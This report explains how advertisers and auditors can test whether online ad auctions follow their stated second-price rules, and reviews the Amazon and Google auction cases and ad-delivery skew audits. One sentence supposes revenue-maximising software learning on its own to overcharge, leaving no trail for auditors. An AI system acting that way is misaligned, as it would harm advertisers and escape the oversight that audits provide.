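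An advertiser raises its bid from 2.00 to 2.02 dollars per click, and its clicks rise from 1,000 to 1,005. If its bid doesn't affect the price of the clicks it was already winning, its spending should rise by between 10.00 and 10.10 dollars, because the five extra clicks cost between 2.00 and 2.02 dollars each. Under a first-price rule, spending would rise by 30.10 dollars, from 2,000 to 2,030.10 (1,005 × 2.02), because the advertiser also pays two cents more for each of the original 1,000 clicks.

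The average price per click is a much worse guide, because it can rise even when the auction is honest. Suppose the 1,000 clicks cost 1.50 dollars on average in an honest second-price auction. The advertiser raises its bid to 3.00 and wins 400 more clicks, in auctions where the highest rival bid was between 2.00 and 3.00. If these cost 2.50 on average, its average price rises from 1.50 to 1.79. The average rises because the advertiser is now winning more expensive auctions too, but an advertiser could easily mistake this for cheating.

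Random variation makes the test harder than in the example. The advertiser can't enter the same auction twice, so it has to compare one group of auctions at 2.00 with another at 2.02. The two rules differ by about 20 dollars in the example, but chance alone would typically shift the comparison by about 22 dollars if clicks arrive independently and all cost 1.50. With 100,000 clicks at each bid, the rules would differ by about 2,000 dollars, while chance would typically shift the comparison by only about 220 dollars.

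### Four exchanges that announced second-price auctions

Wilson's company, AdRoll, bids in online ad auctions for its customers. Wilson compared AdRoll's bids with the prices it paid on four exchanges, using only auctions that the exchanges had declared to be second-price. On exchange A, AdRoll regularly won impressions for a small fraction of its bid, as one would expect. On exchange B, it usually paid exactly what it had bid. On exchange C, it often paid its full bid or about 90% of it. It's hard to see why a rival's bid would so often be 90% of AdRoll's. Exchange D showed neither pattern, but AdRoll almost never won there at a low price.

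AdRoll also had a model of how high rivals bid, which allowed a further check. In a second-price auction, an advertiser that bids its true value b gains on average

$$\int_0^{b} F(z)\,dz$$

per auction, where F(z) is the probability that every rival bids less than z. In the earlier example F(z) is z/4, and a bid of 3 gives the same 1.13 dollars. AdRoll's actual gains came fairly close to the prediction on exchange A and fell far short on the other three.

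This is suggestive, but Wilson accepts there may be harmless explanations. Rivals may bid differently on different exchanges, or AdRoll may have misunderstood some exchanges' messages about which rule applied. A high reserve could also explain why cheap wins were so rare on exchange D, although a fixed reserve wouldn't repeatedly equal 90% of AdRoll's bid.

AdRoll could protect itself without settling the matter. It trained a model to predict when it would have to pay close to its full bid, and bid less in those cases. In its own trials, this earned considerably more than trusting the exchanges' labels.

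### Testing whether today's bids set tomorrow's reserve

An auction can pass these tests and still penalise honest bidding later. If an exchange uses an advertiser's past bids to set that advertiser's future reserve price, a high bid today raises tomorrow's prices. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018), by Lahaie, Munoz Medina, Sivan and Vassilvitskii, examines how an advertiser could detect this when it sees only the prices it pays and not the reserve. The advertiser could raise some bids today and check whether prices are higher tomorrow, but this experiment can go wrong in two ways.

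A bidder can test an auction by adding a fixed amount to every bid, but the reserve price may then fall even though every bid rose. Suppose an advertiser bids 1 dollar in 60% of auctions and 3 dollars in the rest, and the seller picks the reserve that would earn the most if there were no other bidders. A reserve of 1 dollar would earn 1 dollar per auction and a reserve of 3 dollars would earn 40% of 3 dollars, or 1.20, so the seller chooses 3. If the advertiser adds 50 cents to every bid, a reserve of 1.50 would earn 1.50 per auction and a reserve of 3.50 would earn 1.40, so the seller lowers the reserve to 1.50. Raising every bid by 10% avoids this problem because the best reserve also rises by 10%.

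The other mistake is to raise bids in a random half of all auctions. Sellers often calculate a separate reserve for each segment of their traffic, such as mobile visitors to one newspaper's site. If half of the bids in every segment go up, both halves will face the same reserve the next day, and comparing them will show no difference. The advertiser has to change all its bids in some segments and none in others, so it has to guess how the seller divides its traffic. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, add that the effect is harder to detect when business considerations limit which reserves a seller can choose.

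*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019), by Deng and Lahaie, combines a test of individual auctions with a test across days. Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, gives the details. On the first day the advertiser multiplies all its bids in each segment by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. On later days it returns to bidding its true values and calculates

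$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\beta_j - 1)\,\bar u_j$$

where n is the number of segments, β_j is the factor used in segment j, and ū_j is the advertiser's average gain there on the later day. If past bids don't matter, the result should be close to zero. A negative result means that segments with high bids did worse afterwards, as they would if the seller had raised their reserves. A positive result points to throttling, in which an exchange stops inviting bids from advertisers that have bid low. Because the test measures the effect on the advertiser's gains, it can detect either practice without knowing which one to look for.

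### What the experiments found

Deng tried both tests on more than 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange, covering one large advertiser over seven days. The bids were real, but Deng simulated the auction rules to know the right answers. The simulated exchange used the first day's bids to set reserve prices. Over the next six days, it moved in steps from a pure second-price rule to a pure first-price rule, with each winner paying a weighted average of its own bid and the second price.

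The test of individual auctions raised no false alarms under the pure second-price rule. When the winner's own bid made up at least 40% of the price, changing bids by 1% was enough to detect its influence. When it made up only 20%, a 1% change was too small, but a 5% change was enough.

Changing bids by 20% on the first day revealed the link between bids and later reserves under every rule except the pure first-price one. The test can't work under that rule because an advertiser that bids its true value in a first-price auction gains nothing, regardless of the reserve. Changing bids by up to 10% reduced the advertiser's first-day gains by about 1%, while changes of up to 20% reduced them by just over 3% and changes of up to 40% by about 13%.

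Deng also simulated an exchange that used the advertiser's total gains over several days to decide how to treat the advertiser. Changes of 20% revealed this when the total covered two days, but changes of 40% were needed when it covered four.

These results show that the tests can work for an advertiser with a lot of data. But the rivals' bids in the records were fixed, while real rivals may react. Deng also had to assume that the advertiser's recorded bids were its true values. An exchange could also try to avoid detection by spreading the effect of past bids over several weeks.

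### Measuring how far an auction departs from the rule

Deng also describes a score, introduced in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020), that shows how far an auction is from being incentive compatible. It treats each click as worth exactly what the advertiser bid and measures how much the advertiser's apparent gain rises with its bids.

In the example with 1,000 clicks at an average of 1.50 dollars, a bid of 2.00 dollars produces an apparent gain (clicks times bid, minus spending) of 500 dollars. Raising the bid to 2.02 produces 1,005 clicks and spending of about 1,510 dollars, so the apparent gain rises to about 520. Dividing that 20-dollar rise by 1% of the original clicks times the original bid, which is also 20 dollars, gives a score of 1, as an incentive-compatible auction should. A first-price auction scores 0 because advertisers pay what they bid, so their apparent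 gain is always zero. If the winner's own bid makes up 20% of the price, the score is 0.8.

The score lets a bidder compare different practices. In simulations based on Google's data, Deng found that setting revenue-maximising reserves from past bids lowered a second-price auction's score from 1.0 to about 0.8, the same effect as charging a blend of 20% first price and 80% second price. But the score doesn't show how much less an advertiser should bid. For this, *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) estimates the advertiser's regret, or how much more it could have gained by not bidding its true value.

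The auctioneer's own staff can run a cleaner test by replaying a recorded auction with only one bid changed. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) describes this as a common method. The researchers replayed 1,000 auctions, multiplying one ad's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2, to check that raising a bid never eliminated the ad.

An auditor with a frozen copy of the software could choose every bidder's bid. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, calculate how many trials such an audit would take. Finding a single violation among all possible combinations of bids would take too many trials to be practical. With 20 bidders who can each bid high or low, there are about a million combinations, and the number doubles with each extra bidder. It's much easier to catch an auction if removing every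 violation would mean changing its results in, for example, at least 1% of combinations. The number of trials then grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders.

### When an auctioneer can cheat unnoticed

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask when an auctioneer can break its own rule without any bidder being able to tell. They assume the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, and they call a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, if you bid 100 dollars in a second-price auction and have to pay 99, the runner-up may have bid 99, or the auctioneer may have invented that bid. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

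An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't increase its profit by breaking the rules in a way no bidder could detect. The first-price auction is credible in the model that uses this definition, because the winner knows its own bid and would notice being charged any other price. The auctioneer could secretly pass over the highest bidder, but it would then earn less.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, is credible and incentive compatible. The auctioneer could invent rival bids, but it would risk driving out the last real bidder. But an ascending auction takes several rounds of messages, and some online auctions have to finish within milliseconds. Akbarpour and Li prove that when only winners pay, no revenue-maximising auction can be credible, incentive compatible and over in a single round of bids.

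Their definition concerns what bidders can learn from one auction, but an advertiser may take part in millions. Paying 99% of your bid could be innocent in a single auction, but it is very hard to explain innocently if it happens ten thousand times, whatever you bid. The tests above work because they use this repetition.

An advertiser's tests can detect only prices that depend on its own bids. Suppose an exchange adds a fake rival bid of 1.80 dollars to every auction without looking at the real bids. The advertiser can't distinguish this from a fixed reserve price of 1.80 dollars. The advertiser still does best by bidding its true value, so the auction passes the test, even if the exchange had promised that there was no reserve. An auditor would need the exchange's records of the losing bids to catch this.

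A seller can also hide a breach in a first-price auction. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller that knows its own costs and tells each bidder the reserve privately. In the paper's example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 dollars with equal probability, and the seller should set a reserve of 1 dollar. The first bidder bids 1.67. The seller then tells the second that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid, so it earns 1.83 on average instead of 1.67. Whoever wins pays what it bid and has no reason to complain. Announcing the reserve publicly would prevent this.

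### When software does the bidding

Many advertisers now give an automated bidder a budget or a target cost per sale, and it bids for them. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) show that an advertiser using one can gain by misstating its budget, even if every auction follows the second-price rule exactly.

In their example, two advertisers, here called A and B, compete for ads on four searches. The table gives the dollar value of each search.

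| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser A has a budget of 20 dollars and advertiser B has 49. If A reports its true budget, the automated bidders may settle on bidding 70% of value for A and 91% for B. A then wins the first two searches, worth 42.10 dollars, and pays 19.11. If A reports a budget of only 10 dollars, the bidders can settle on 100% for A and about 22% for B. A then wins the first three searches, worth 72.10 dollars, and pays 10. B doesn't compete for the third search because winning both the third and fourth would cost 50 dollars, one more than its budget.

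Reporting the true budget can also lead to this better result, but A can't count on it, so incentive compatibility is hard to define here. Alimohammadi and colleagues require the worst result of telling the truth to be at least as good as the best result of misreporting, and neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this standard. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the worst results of truth-telling and misreporting with each other, and likewise the best results. Second-price auctions meet these weaker standards when advertisers report a target cost per sale.

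This means an advertiser's gain from misreporting its budget is not evidence that the auctioneer broke its rule. Simply comparing results before and after a budget change is also unreliable, because the new budget can change every rival's bids, and even unchanged budgets can lead to different results.

### What an advertiser needs to run the tests

For the basic test, an advertiser needs its total clicks and total spending at each bid level. If it varies its bids at random from one auction to the next, it also needs the price of each impression or click it wins. Deng notes that a common technical standard for ad exchanges includes messages giving the price after each auction. If a platform reports only a daily average price across all bids, the advertiser can't separate the cost of the extra clicks it gets from bidding higher from the cost of those it was already winning.

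The advertiser must also control its bids. If it can set only a budget or a target, it can test only the combined response of the automated bidder and the auction. A platform that runs both could help by letting auditors set exact bids in a small random share of auctions.

Getting enough clicks is probably the hardest requirement for small advertisers. Even an advertiser that tested both bid levels at once and got 1,000 clicks a month at each would need more than eight years to collect the 100,000 clicks per level in the earlier example. Larger bid changes would shorten the wait but cost more. An agency that bids for many small advertisers could pool their results, but if the exchange sets reserve prices client by client, the agency would still have to test each client separately for reserves based on past bids.

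## What the Amazon and Google auction cases revealed

Three American court cases show how long a change in an auction's pricing can go unnoticed when advertisers lack the data to test for it. One concerns the ads in Amazon's search results, another the ads in Google's search results, and the third the software Google uses to sell ads on other companies' websites. The allegations against Amazon have not yet gone to trial, but judges have ruled against Google in both of its cases.

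### The price Amazon described and the price it allegedly charged

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Amazon on 31 August 2026, joined by 22 states. The FTC alleges that for more than seven years Amazon secretly raised the prices that over a million brands and sellers paid for ads, probably taking tens of billions of dollars from them. Amazon denies misleading anyone.

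Amazon had told advertisers that it ran a generalised second-price auction. Morton's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* describes an example from Amazon's training materials in which three sellers bid 75, 60 and 45 cents for a click, and the highest bidder wins and pays about 61 cents.

According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FTC alleges that Amazon really set the price in two stages. Its software first worked out the second price, which is 61 cents in this example. It then calculated a soft reserve, an estimate of what the ad slot was worth, and charged that instead if it was higher. The winner's bid was the only ceiling. If b is the winning bid, p the second price and s the soft reserve, the advertiser pays

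$$\min\big(b,\ \max(p,\, s)\big)$$

The table applies this to the training example, with invented soft reserves.

| Soft reserve | What the winner pays | Surcharge over the second price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 61 cents | None |
| 70 cents | 70 cents | 9 cents |
| 90 cents | 75 cents, its full bid | 14 cents |

With an ordinary reserve of 90 cents, Amazon would have rejected all three sellers' bids and earned nothing. This risk usually deters auctioneers from setting their minimum too high. A soft reserve removes that risk, because the ad still runs and the winner pays its full bid.

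The two sides largely agree on how the pricing works. Amazon explains that a winner who bids above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and any other winner pays their own bid. The two sides disagree about whether Amazon misled advertisers and whether advertisers lost any money.

### What advertisers paid and what Amazon told them

Amazon's staff tracked the share of clicks for which advertisers paid their full bid. For Sponsored Products, by far the largest of the ad types in the suit, PPC Land reports that this share was 4% in autumn 2020, 30–40% in 2021, 70% in 2022 and 79.1% in 2024, though it fell to between 52% and 64% over five weeks in late 2023. By 2024 there was little room left for increases. According to an internal plan, future price growth was limited "unless we can nudge advertisers to increase their bids."

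The FTC alleges that Amazon continued to describe its auction as second-price in training courses, sales presentations and a developer guide that stayed online until July 2026. In February 2024, the chief executive of one advertiser asked whether he would pay $5 if he bid $5 and his competitors bid between $1.50 and $2.00. The reply explained the second-price rule and gave an example in which a $2 bid beats a $1 bid and costs $1.01. The chief executive then bid $5 on every keyword.

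PPC Land counts seven agencies in Amazon's partner network that might have been expected to check the rule but instead published it as guidance for their clients, the latest in February 2026. According to an internal document from 2023 that Morton quotes, many advertisers bid as much as $100 or $1,000 a click because they trusted Amazon not to charge them their bids. With bids that high, the soft reserve was practically the only limit on what Amazon could charge.

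Since 2018, Amazon has told advertisers on its campaign page that their bid is the most they could pay. This is also true of a second-price auction, so the statement would not have alerted anyone to a change. According to the complaint, Amazon first mentioned reserve prices on its website in October 2025, on a single support page. In March 2026 it added that the price could exceed the runner-up's bid.

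### Why advertisers couldn't confirm it

Amazon doesn't show advertisers the runner-up's bid or the price of each click. Its reports give averages for each keyword, with desktop and mobile ads combined. Suppose an advertiser bids 2 dollars and the report shows an average price of 1.90. That average could come from an honest auction in which the runner-up always bid 1.89, or from an auction that charged the full 2 dollars for 80% of clicks and 1.50 for the rest.

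Automatic bidding makes the average even less informative. Amazon's software can raise a bid for some placements by up to 900%, for example from $2 to $20. An Amazon manager observed in 2020 that advertisers using these adjustments don't know what they bid, so they can't tell whether they paid the full amount.

The timing of the increases also hid them. According to the complaint, Amazon allowed larger surcharges around Prime Day, Black Friday and Christmas, when competition for ads pushes prices up anyway. One employee wrote that holiday demand had masked the price increases in a 2018 experiment. The head of Sponsored Products auctions later explained that the company relaxed its limits when there were enough "confounders", such as seasonality, to make the effect hard to detect. A confounder is another possible cause of the same change, which auditors normally try to eliminate.

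The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) claims that customers could not discover the surcharges. That may be too strong for the largest advertisers, who, Amazon points out, can get hourly data for each keyword and placement. An advertiser that switched off automatic bidding could have checked for surcharges by varying its bid slightly, as in the tests described earlier. If four in five clicks cost the full bid, raising the bid by 5% would have added roughly 4% to the price of clicks the advertiser was already winning, when it should have added nothing. But the advertiser would have needed a reason to run the test, and would have had to avoid weeks when everyone's prices were changing.

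### The price spike of December 2021

In December 2021, advertisers came closest to working out what was happening. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, on 10 December the auction team effectively removed its limit on the surcharge for each click, and prices jumped over the next five days. From 13 December, more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. Agencies with thousands of clients reported that prices for branded keywords had risen across the board in a single day, although nobody had changed their bids. They said the pricing seemed close to that of a first-price auction.

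If the complaint is accurate, their suspicion was largely correct. They probably noticed the change on branded keywords (searches for a company's own name) because few rivals bid on them, so the second price should be far below the winner's bid. An auditor looking for this kind of overcharging should therefore start with the least competitive auctions.

On 17 December a vice president called an emergency meeting. By 20 December the team had drafted a reply for account managers that attributed the spike to Black Friday and Cyber Monday shopping patterns. One account manager asked whether the spike had any other cause and was told to pass on the prepared message. In February a director said that an internal summary should not mention the second-price auction. A colleague objected that the new draft implied Amazon had played no part in the price changes, but the final version mentioned neither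 the second-price rule nor reserves.

Prices jumped again on Prime Day in July 2023, when a grocery advertiser reported increases of more than 90%. Morton reports that Amazon responded by adding alarms and caps to prevent such obvious spikes. Amazon therefore seems to have learned from the complaints how large an increase advertisers would notice.

The plaintiffs filed a less redacted complaint in the autumn. Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reports that the new passages describe an alleged scheme to manipulate auction results to meet corporate financial targets. According to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*, they also describe alleged price increases of up to 250%, intended to bring in $87 million worldwide.

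### Amazon's defence

Amazon argues that its auction has become much better for advertisers. In its early years, the auction gave great weight to the size of the bid, but it now gives more weight to relevance, meaning how likely a shopper is to find the ad useful. In 2024, about 92% of winning Sponsored Products ads did not have the highest bid, and the average winner was about the 128th-highest bidder. Amazon says relevant ads were winning with such low bids that it was selling its best slots for less than they were worth. It introduced soft reserves to correct this and describes them as common in the industry.

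Amazon also argues that advertisers suffered no harm. After inflation, the average price of a click was the same in 2024 as in 2019. The share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by more than 24% from 2021 to 2025, so advertisers got more for their money. Amazon estimates that choosing ads by relevance as well as bid, rather than by bid alone, saved advertisers over $8 billion in those years.

Amazon disputes the deception charge by arguing that advertisers set their bids by watching what they pay and sell, not by reading about auction rules. It reports that 80% of bid changes came within a day of the previous change. When newspapers covered its use of reserves, few advertisers contacted the company and advertisers' spending did not change. Amazon calls the outdated training materials marginal. Three of the courses the FTC cites had 1,849 enrolments in total, and only 928 people watched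 one of the videos over two and a half years.

Some of this is persuasive. An advertiser that cares only about sales per dollar may never think about the auction rule, and showing shoppers more relevant ads is a real improvement. But a flat average price doesn't show that the surcharge was harmless, because prices might have fallen without it. Amazon reports that the average winning bid fell by 50% between 2019 and 2024. If bids halved while prices kept up with inflation, the average price must have at least doubled as a share of the average bid. Closer competition or a change in which advertisers were winning could explain part of that, but it is also what one would expect if the soft reserve was taking a growing share of each bid.

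### What the price should be compared with

Amazon and the FTC can both be right because they compare the same price with different counterfactuals. Suppose the training example had two more bidders, offering $3 and $2 for ads that have little to do with the search. An auction that ranked ads by bid alone would choose the $3 ad and charge about $2.01. Amazon's auction would instead choose the relevant ad with a bid of 75 cents. If the soft reserve were 90 cents, that advertiser would pay its full bid of 75 cents.

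Amazon compares the 75 cents with $2.01 and finds a saving of $1.26 a click. The FTC instead compares it with 61 cents, the price the same auction had already computed, and finds a surcharge of 14 cents. The FTC's comparison is the relevant one for judging deception, because 61 cents is the price Amazon's training materials described. Amazon could have ranked ads by relevance without adding a soft reserve, so the savings from relevance don't justify the surcharge.

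However, the harm depends on what advertisers would have paid had they known the real rule and bid less, so the surcharge doesn't directly measure it either. Suppose two equally relevant advertisers each value a click at anything from 0 to 3 dollars, with every value equally likely. In a second-price auction, they bid what a click is worth to them, and the average price is 1 dollar. In an openly first-price auction, their best strategy is to bid half their value, and the average price is again 1 dollar. If they think the auction is second-price when it is really first-price, they bid their full value, and the winner pays 2 dollars on average.

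In this example the deception doubles the price, but only if the advertisers never learn from what they pay. The harm in the real case therefore depends heavily on how far advertisers adjusted their bids. Amazon's figures on frequent bid changes suggest that advertisers were attentive, though automated tools made many of the changes and may have been responding to sales rather than prices. The drop in winning bids could also mean that some advertisers had learned to bid less.

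The internal evidence mostly suggests that advertisers had not adjusted their bids. According to Morton, Amazon extended a 2023 experiment with higher surcharges after seeing no significant change in bids or budgets, then made the higher limit permanent. In January 2025 its engineers estimated how much advertisers could save that year by lowering their bids as far as possible. The figure was redacted from the first public complaint, but advertisers would have had little left to save if they had already adjusted. Amazon also seems to have thought the auction rule was important when it was the buyer. After a large ad exchange switched to first-price auctions, Amazon immediately began bidding much lower there.

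### How Google raised search prices in small steps

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 for monopolising internet search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads shown beside the results. Much of the evidence about ad prices came from Google's own documents and employees.

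The judge found that Google had several ways to raise prices without changing the basic second-price rule. One, known as squashing, reduced the influence of ad quality on the ranking, which brought the runner-up closer to the winner. In a simple version of such an auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid multiplied by the ratio of the runner-up's quality score to its own. If the runner-up bids $2 and has half the winner's quality score, the winner pays about $1. If the auctioneer uses the square roots of the quality scores instead, the winner pays about $1.41, which is still only what it needs to beat the runner-up. From 2019, Google also sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, which encouraged advertisers to bid more to stay clear of the runner-up.

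Squashing is harder to detect from outside than Amazon's alleged surcharge. When a soft reserve is above the winning bid, the winner's price rises with its own bid, so an auditor could detect it by changing the bid slightly. Under squashing, the price doesn't depend on the winner's bid, so this test wouldn't detect it.

Jerry Dischler, who then ran Google's ads business, testified in September 2023 that Google had raised prices by as much as 5% for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. He added that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes. The court found that Google raised prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in the auction. An advertiser whose prices normally vary by 10% from week to week is unlikely to notice a 5% increase, but four such increases raise the price by 22%.

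In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, but declined to make it give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches. Advertisers should learn about major changes, but they can't easily check whether Google's description is complete. The changes that led to the order were small enough to overlook, so similar ones might not count as material. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

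### Project Bernanke

Google also runs an exchange where websites sell ad space, and a service that bids there on behalf of advertisers. In 2013 Google introduced a secret programme, Project Bernanke, which used data on past bids to change the bids the service sent to the exchange. Texas and other states, which sued Google in December 2020, allege that Google used the programme to pay websites less than they should have received and used the difference to win more auctions.

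Here is a simplified version of the allegation, ignoring Google's fees. Two of Google's advertisers bid 10 and 8 dollars for a thousand ad views, and an outside bidder offers 6. In an honest second-price auction, the website would get 8 dollars. Google holds back the 8-dollar bid, so the exchange pays the website only 6. Google still charges the winning advertiser 8 and puts the 2-dollar difference into a pool. In the next auction, Google's best advertiser bids 5 dollars and the outsider bids 5.50. Google raises its advertiser's bid to 6 and wins, so the website gets 5.50. Google charges the advertiser 5 dollars and takes the other 50 cents from the pool.

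Neither the website nor the advertiser could detect this from its own records. The website saw that it received 6 dollars, a genuine outside bid, and the advertiser saw that it paid 8 dollars, also a genuine bid. Finding the missing 2 dollars required matching the two records of the same sale, and only Google had both.

The public learned of the programme in April 2021, when Google filed a court document in the Texas case without properly redacting it. The document cited an internal estimate that the programme would bring in 230 million dollars in 2013. Google acknowledged the programme but denied that it was improper, comparing its use of bidding data to that of other companies' buying tools.

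The federal government separately sued Google over its ad technology in January 2023. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to manage their ad space. The ruling was based mainly on how Google had tied these two products together, so it doesn't settle the allegations about Bernanke. At the remedies trial that September, the Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its exchange, while Google offered to change how its products work with competitors' products.

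Private legal claims have followed. PPC Land reports that *The Atlantic* sued Google in January 2026 over several programmes, including Bernanke. A mass arbitration campaign on behalf of American advertisers began in May. Teads, an advertising company, sued in July, and its complaint sets out the arithmetic behind a single ad view.

### What outsiders noticed, and how long it took

The table compares what people outside the companies could see with what became public later. The entries for Amazon and the account of how Bernanke worked are allegations.

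| | Amazon's Sponsored Products | Google's search ads | Project Bernanke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders noticed | Sudden price rises in 2021 and 2023. Some suspected a first-price rule | Rising prices that looked like normal variation | Their own payments or charges, but never both sides of a sale |
| What documents or testimony added | The soft reserve, the share of clicks charged at the full bid, and increases timed to busy seasons | The methods of raising prices, and the decision to do it gradually | The programme's existence and purpose, and its expected revenue |
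| Time until the details became public | About seven years (mid-2019 to August 2026) | About four years for the random swaps (2019 to 2023) | About eight years (2013 to 2021) |

The agencies that complained to Amazon in 2021 had the best outside evidence of the three cases, but their suspicion apparently produced no result for years. Amazon could offer a plausible explanation, and the agencies had no records to refute it. An independent body able to demand the auction logs might have settled the question within weeks.

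### Company documents as audit evidence

Amazon objects that the FTC searched about 1.5 million pages and picked out a few stray remarks. It says employees use email to try out ideas, some of them badly thought through, and that a single email doesn't represent a team's view. This is a fair warning, because a chat message about needing money for Cyber Monday shows what one employee thought, not necessarily why the company acted.

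Routine business records are stronger evidence than emails or testimony, which may reflect only one person's passing thought. Amazon kept weekly reports on how often advertisers paid their full bid, and an auditor could check these against the auction logs. The logs would be better still, because an auditor could use them to recalculate every price. Emails and testimony are more useful for finding out what the logs don't show, such as whether managers timed price increases so that advertisers wouldn't notice.

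Companies can also change what they write down. According to the complaint, an Amazon scientist was told in April 2024 to remove the word "surcharge" from a slide. That July, employees asked ChatGPT for alternatives and chose "performance premium". A search for "surcharge" could therefore miss later documents. Amazon's science website carried a research paper on how advertisers react to pricing changes until a manager had it taken down that September. At Google, employees used chats that were automatically deleted after a day, and both judges criticised the company for failing to preserve evidence.

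If software discovered a similar surcharge by itself while maximising revenue, there might be no discussion of it for an auditor to find, as with a bot that teaches itself to spoof. The auditor would then have to rely on logs and experiments.

### Showing the winner the second bid

In the 1961 paper that introduced the theory of second-price auctions, the economist William Vickrey warned that a seller could use a shill, or fake bidder, to push up the price. He suggested showing the winner the second-best bid so they could verify the price, and also having a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids. The FTC cites his warning and compares Amazon's soft reserve to a shill bid.

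Showing the winner the second bid would have exposed the alleged surcharge in the training example, because the winner would have seen a bid of 60 cents and a charge of 75 cents. But the second bid isn't enough to check the price in auctions that also rank ads by relevance or quality. In the squashing example, the winner would see a rival bid of 2 dollars and a price of 1.41 dollars, and couldn't tell whether that price was correct without knowing both quality scores and the formula. An auctioneer who invents a bid could also show that bid to the winner.

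Vickrey's idea of a third party is therefore more useful today. An outside auditor could take a random sample of auctions, obtain every bid and score, and recalculate the prices without revealing anyone's bid to competitors. To catch a program like Bernanke, the auditor would need the advertisers' original bids and the payments to websites as well as the exchange's own records.

The advertising industry has started to write standards, but they are still unsettled. The Media Rating Council, an American body that audits audience measurement, issued draft standards for auction transparency in September 2025. The next month the Check My Ads Institute, which campaigns against abuses in online advertising, objected that the draft could legitimise secrecy on closed platforms, where one company sells the ad space, runs the auction and reports the results. In January 2026 IAB Tech Lab, which develops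 technical standards for the industry, published definitions for comment. Common definitions would make it easier to say when an auctioneer has broken its stated rule, but advertisers on closed platforms would still need someone with access to the bids to check.

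## Audits of who is shown an ad

An ad auction determines who sees an ad as well as what the advertiser pays. An advertiser can ask for a job ad to go to men and women equally and still find that most of the people who saw it were men. Researchers call this ad-delivery skew. This skew may break US laws against discrimination in housing and employment, even if the advertiser didn't intend it.

### How equal targeting produces an unequal audience

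Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doesn't rank ads by bid alone. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

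Suppose a timber company bids 2 dollars a click for a job ad, and Meta predicts that 1.5% of men and 1% of women would click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad to a man is worth 3 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 2 cents. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5 cents, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. If the best rival ad is instead equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 5 cents, the job ad wins 60% of auctions for men and 40% for women.

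Rival bids can cause the same skew. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click, so the job ad is worth 3 cents for either, but shops pay more to reach women. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount up to 4 cents for a man and up to 6 cents for a woman, the job ad is shown to 75% of the men and 50% of the women, and its audience is again 60% male. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology jobs reached more men because women cost more to reach.

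It is also unclear what the audience should have been. It could be half women, or it could match the platform's users, the people qualified for the job, or the people who would want it. These standards might imply very different audiences for a timber job. Meta's click predictions don't settle the question, because they could be perfectly accurate and still keep the ad from women who would have applied.

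### Running two ads side by side

Auditors can compare two ads instead of deciding what the correct audience for an ad would be. They run both ads at the same time, with the same budget, targeting and objective, and change one feature, such as the picture or the employer. Time of day and demand from other advertisers affect both ads, so a consistent difference between their audiences must come from how the platform and its users respond to that feature.

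The auditor then checks that the difference is too large to be chance. If ads A and B reach n_A and n_B people, of whom shares p_A and p_B are women, and p is the share of women overall, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Chance alone puts the z-statistic outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5% of comparisons. If two ads each reach 2,000 viewers, and women make up 52% of one audience and 46% of the other, z is 3.8. With the same percentages but 200 viewers per ad, z would be 1.2, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

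Race is harder to measure, because Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad. Auditors use voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They upload a list of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and then infer viewers' race from their location.

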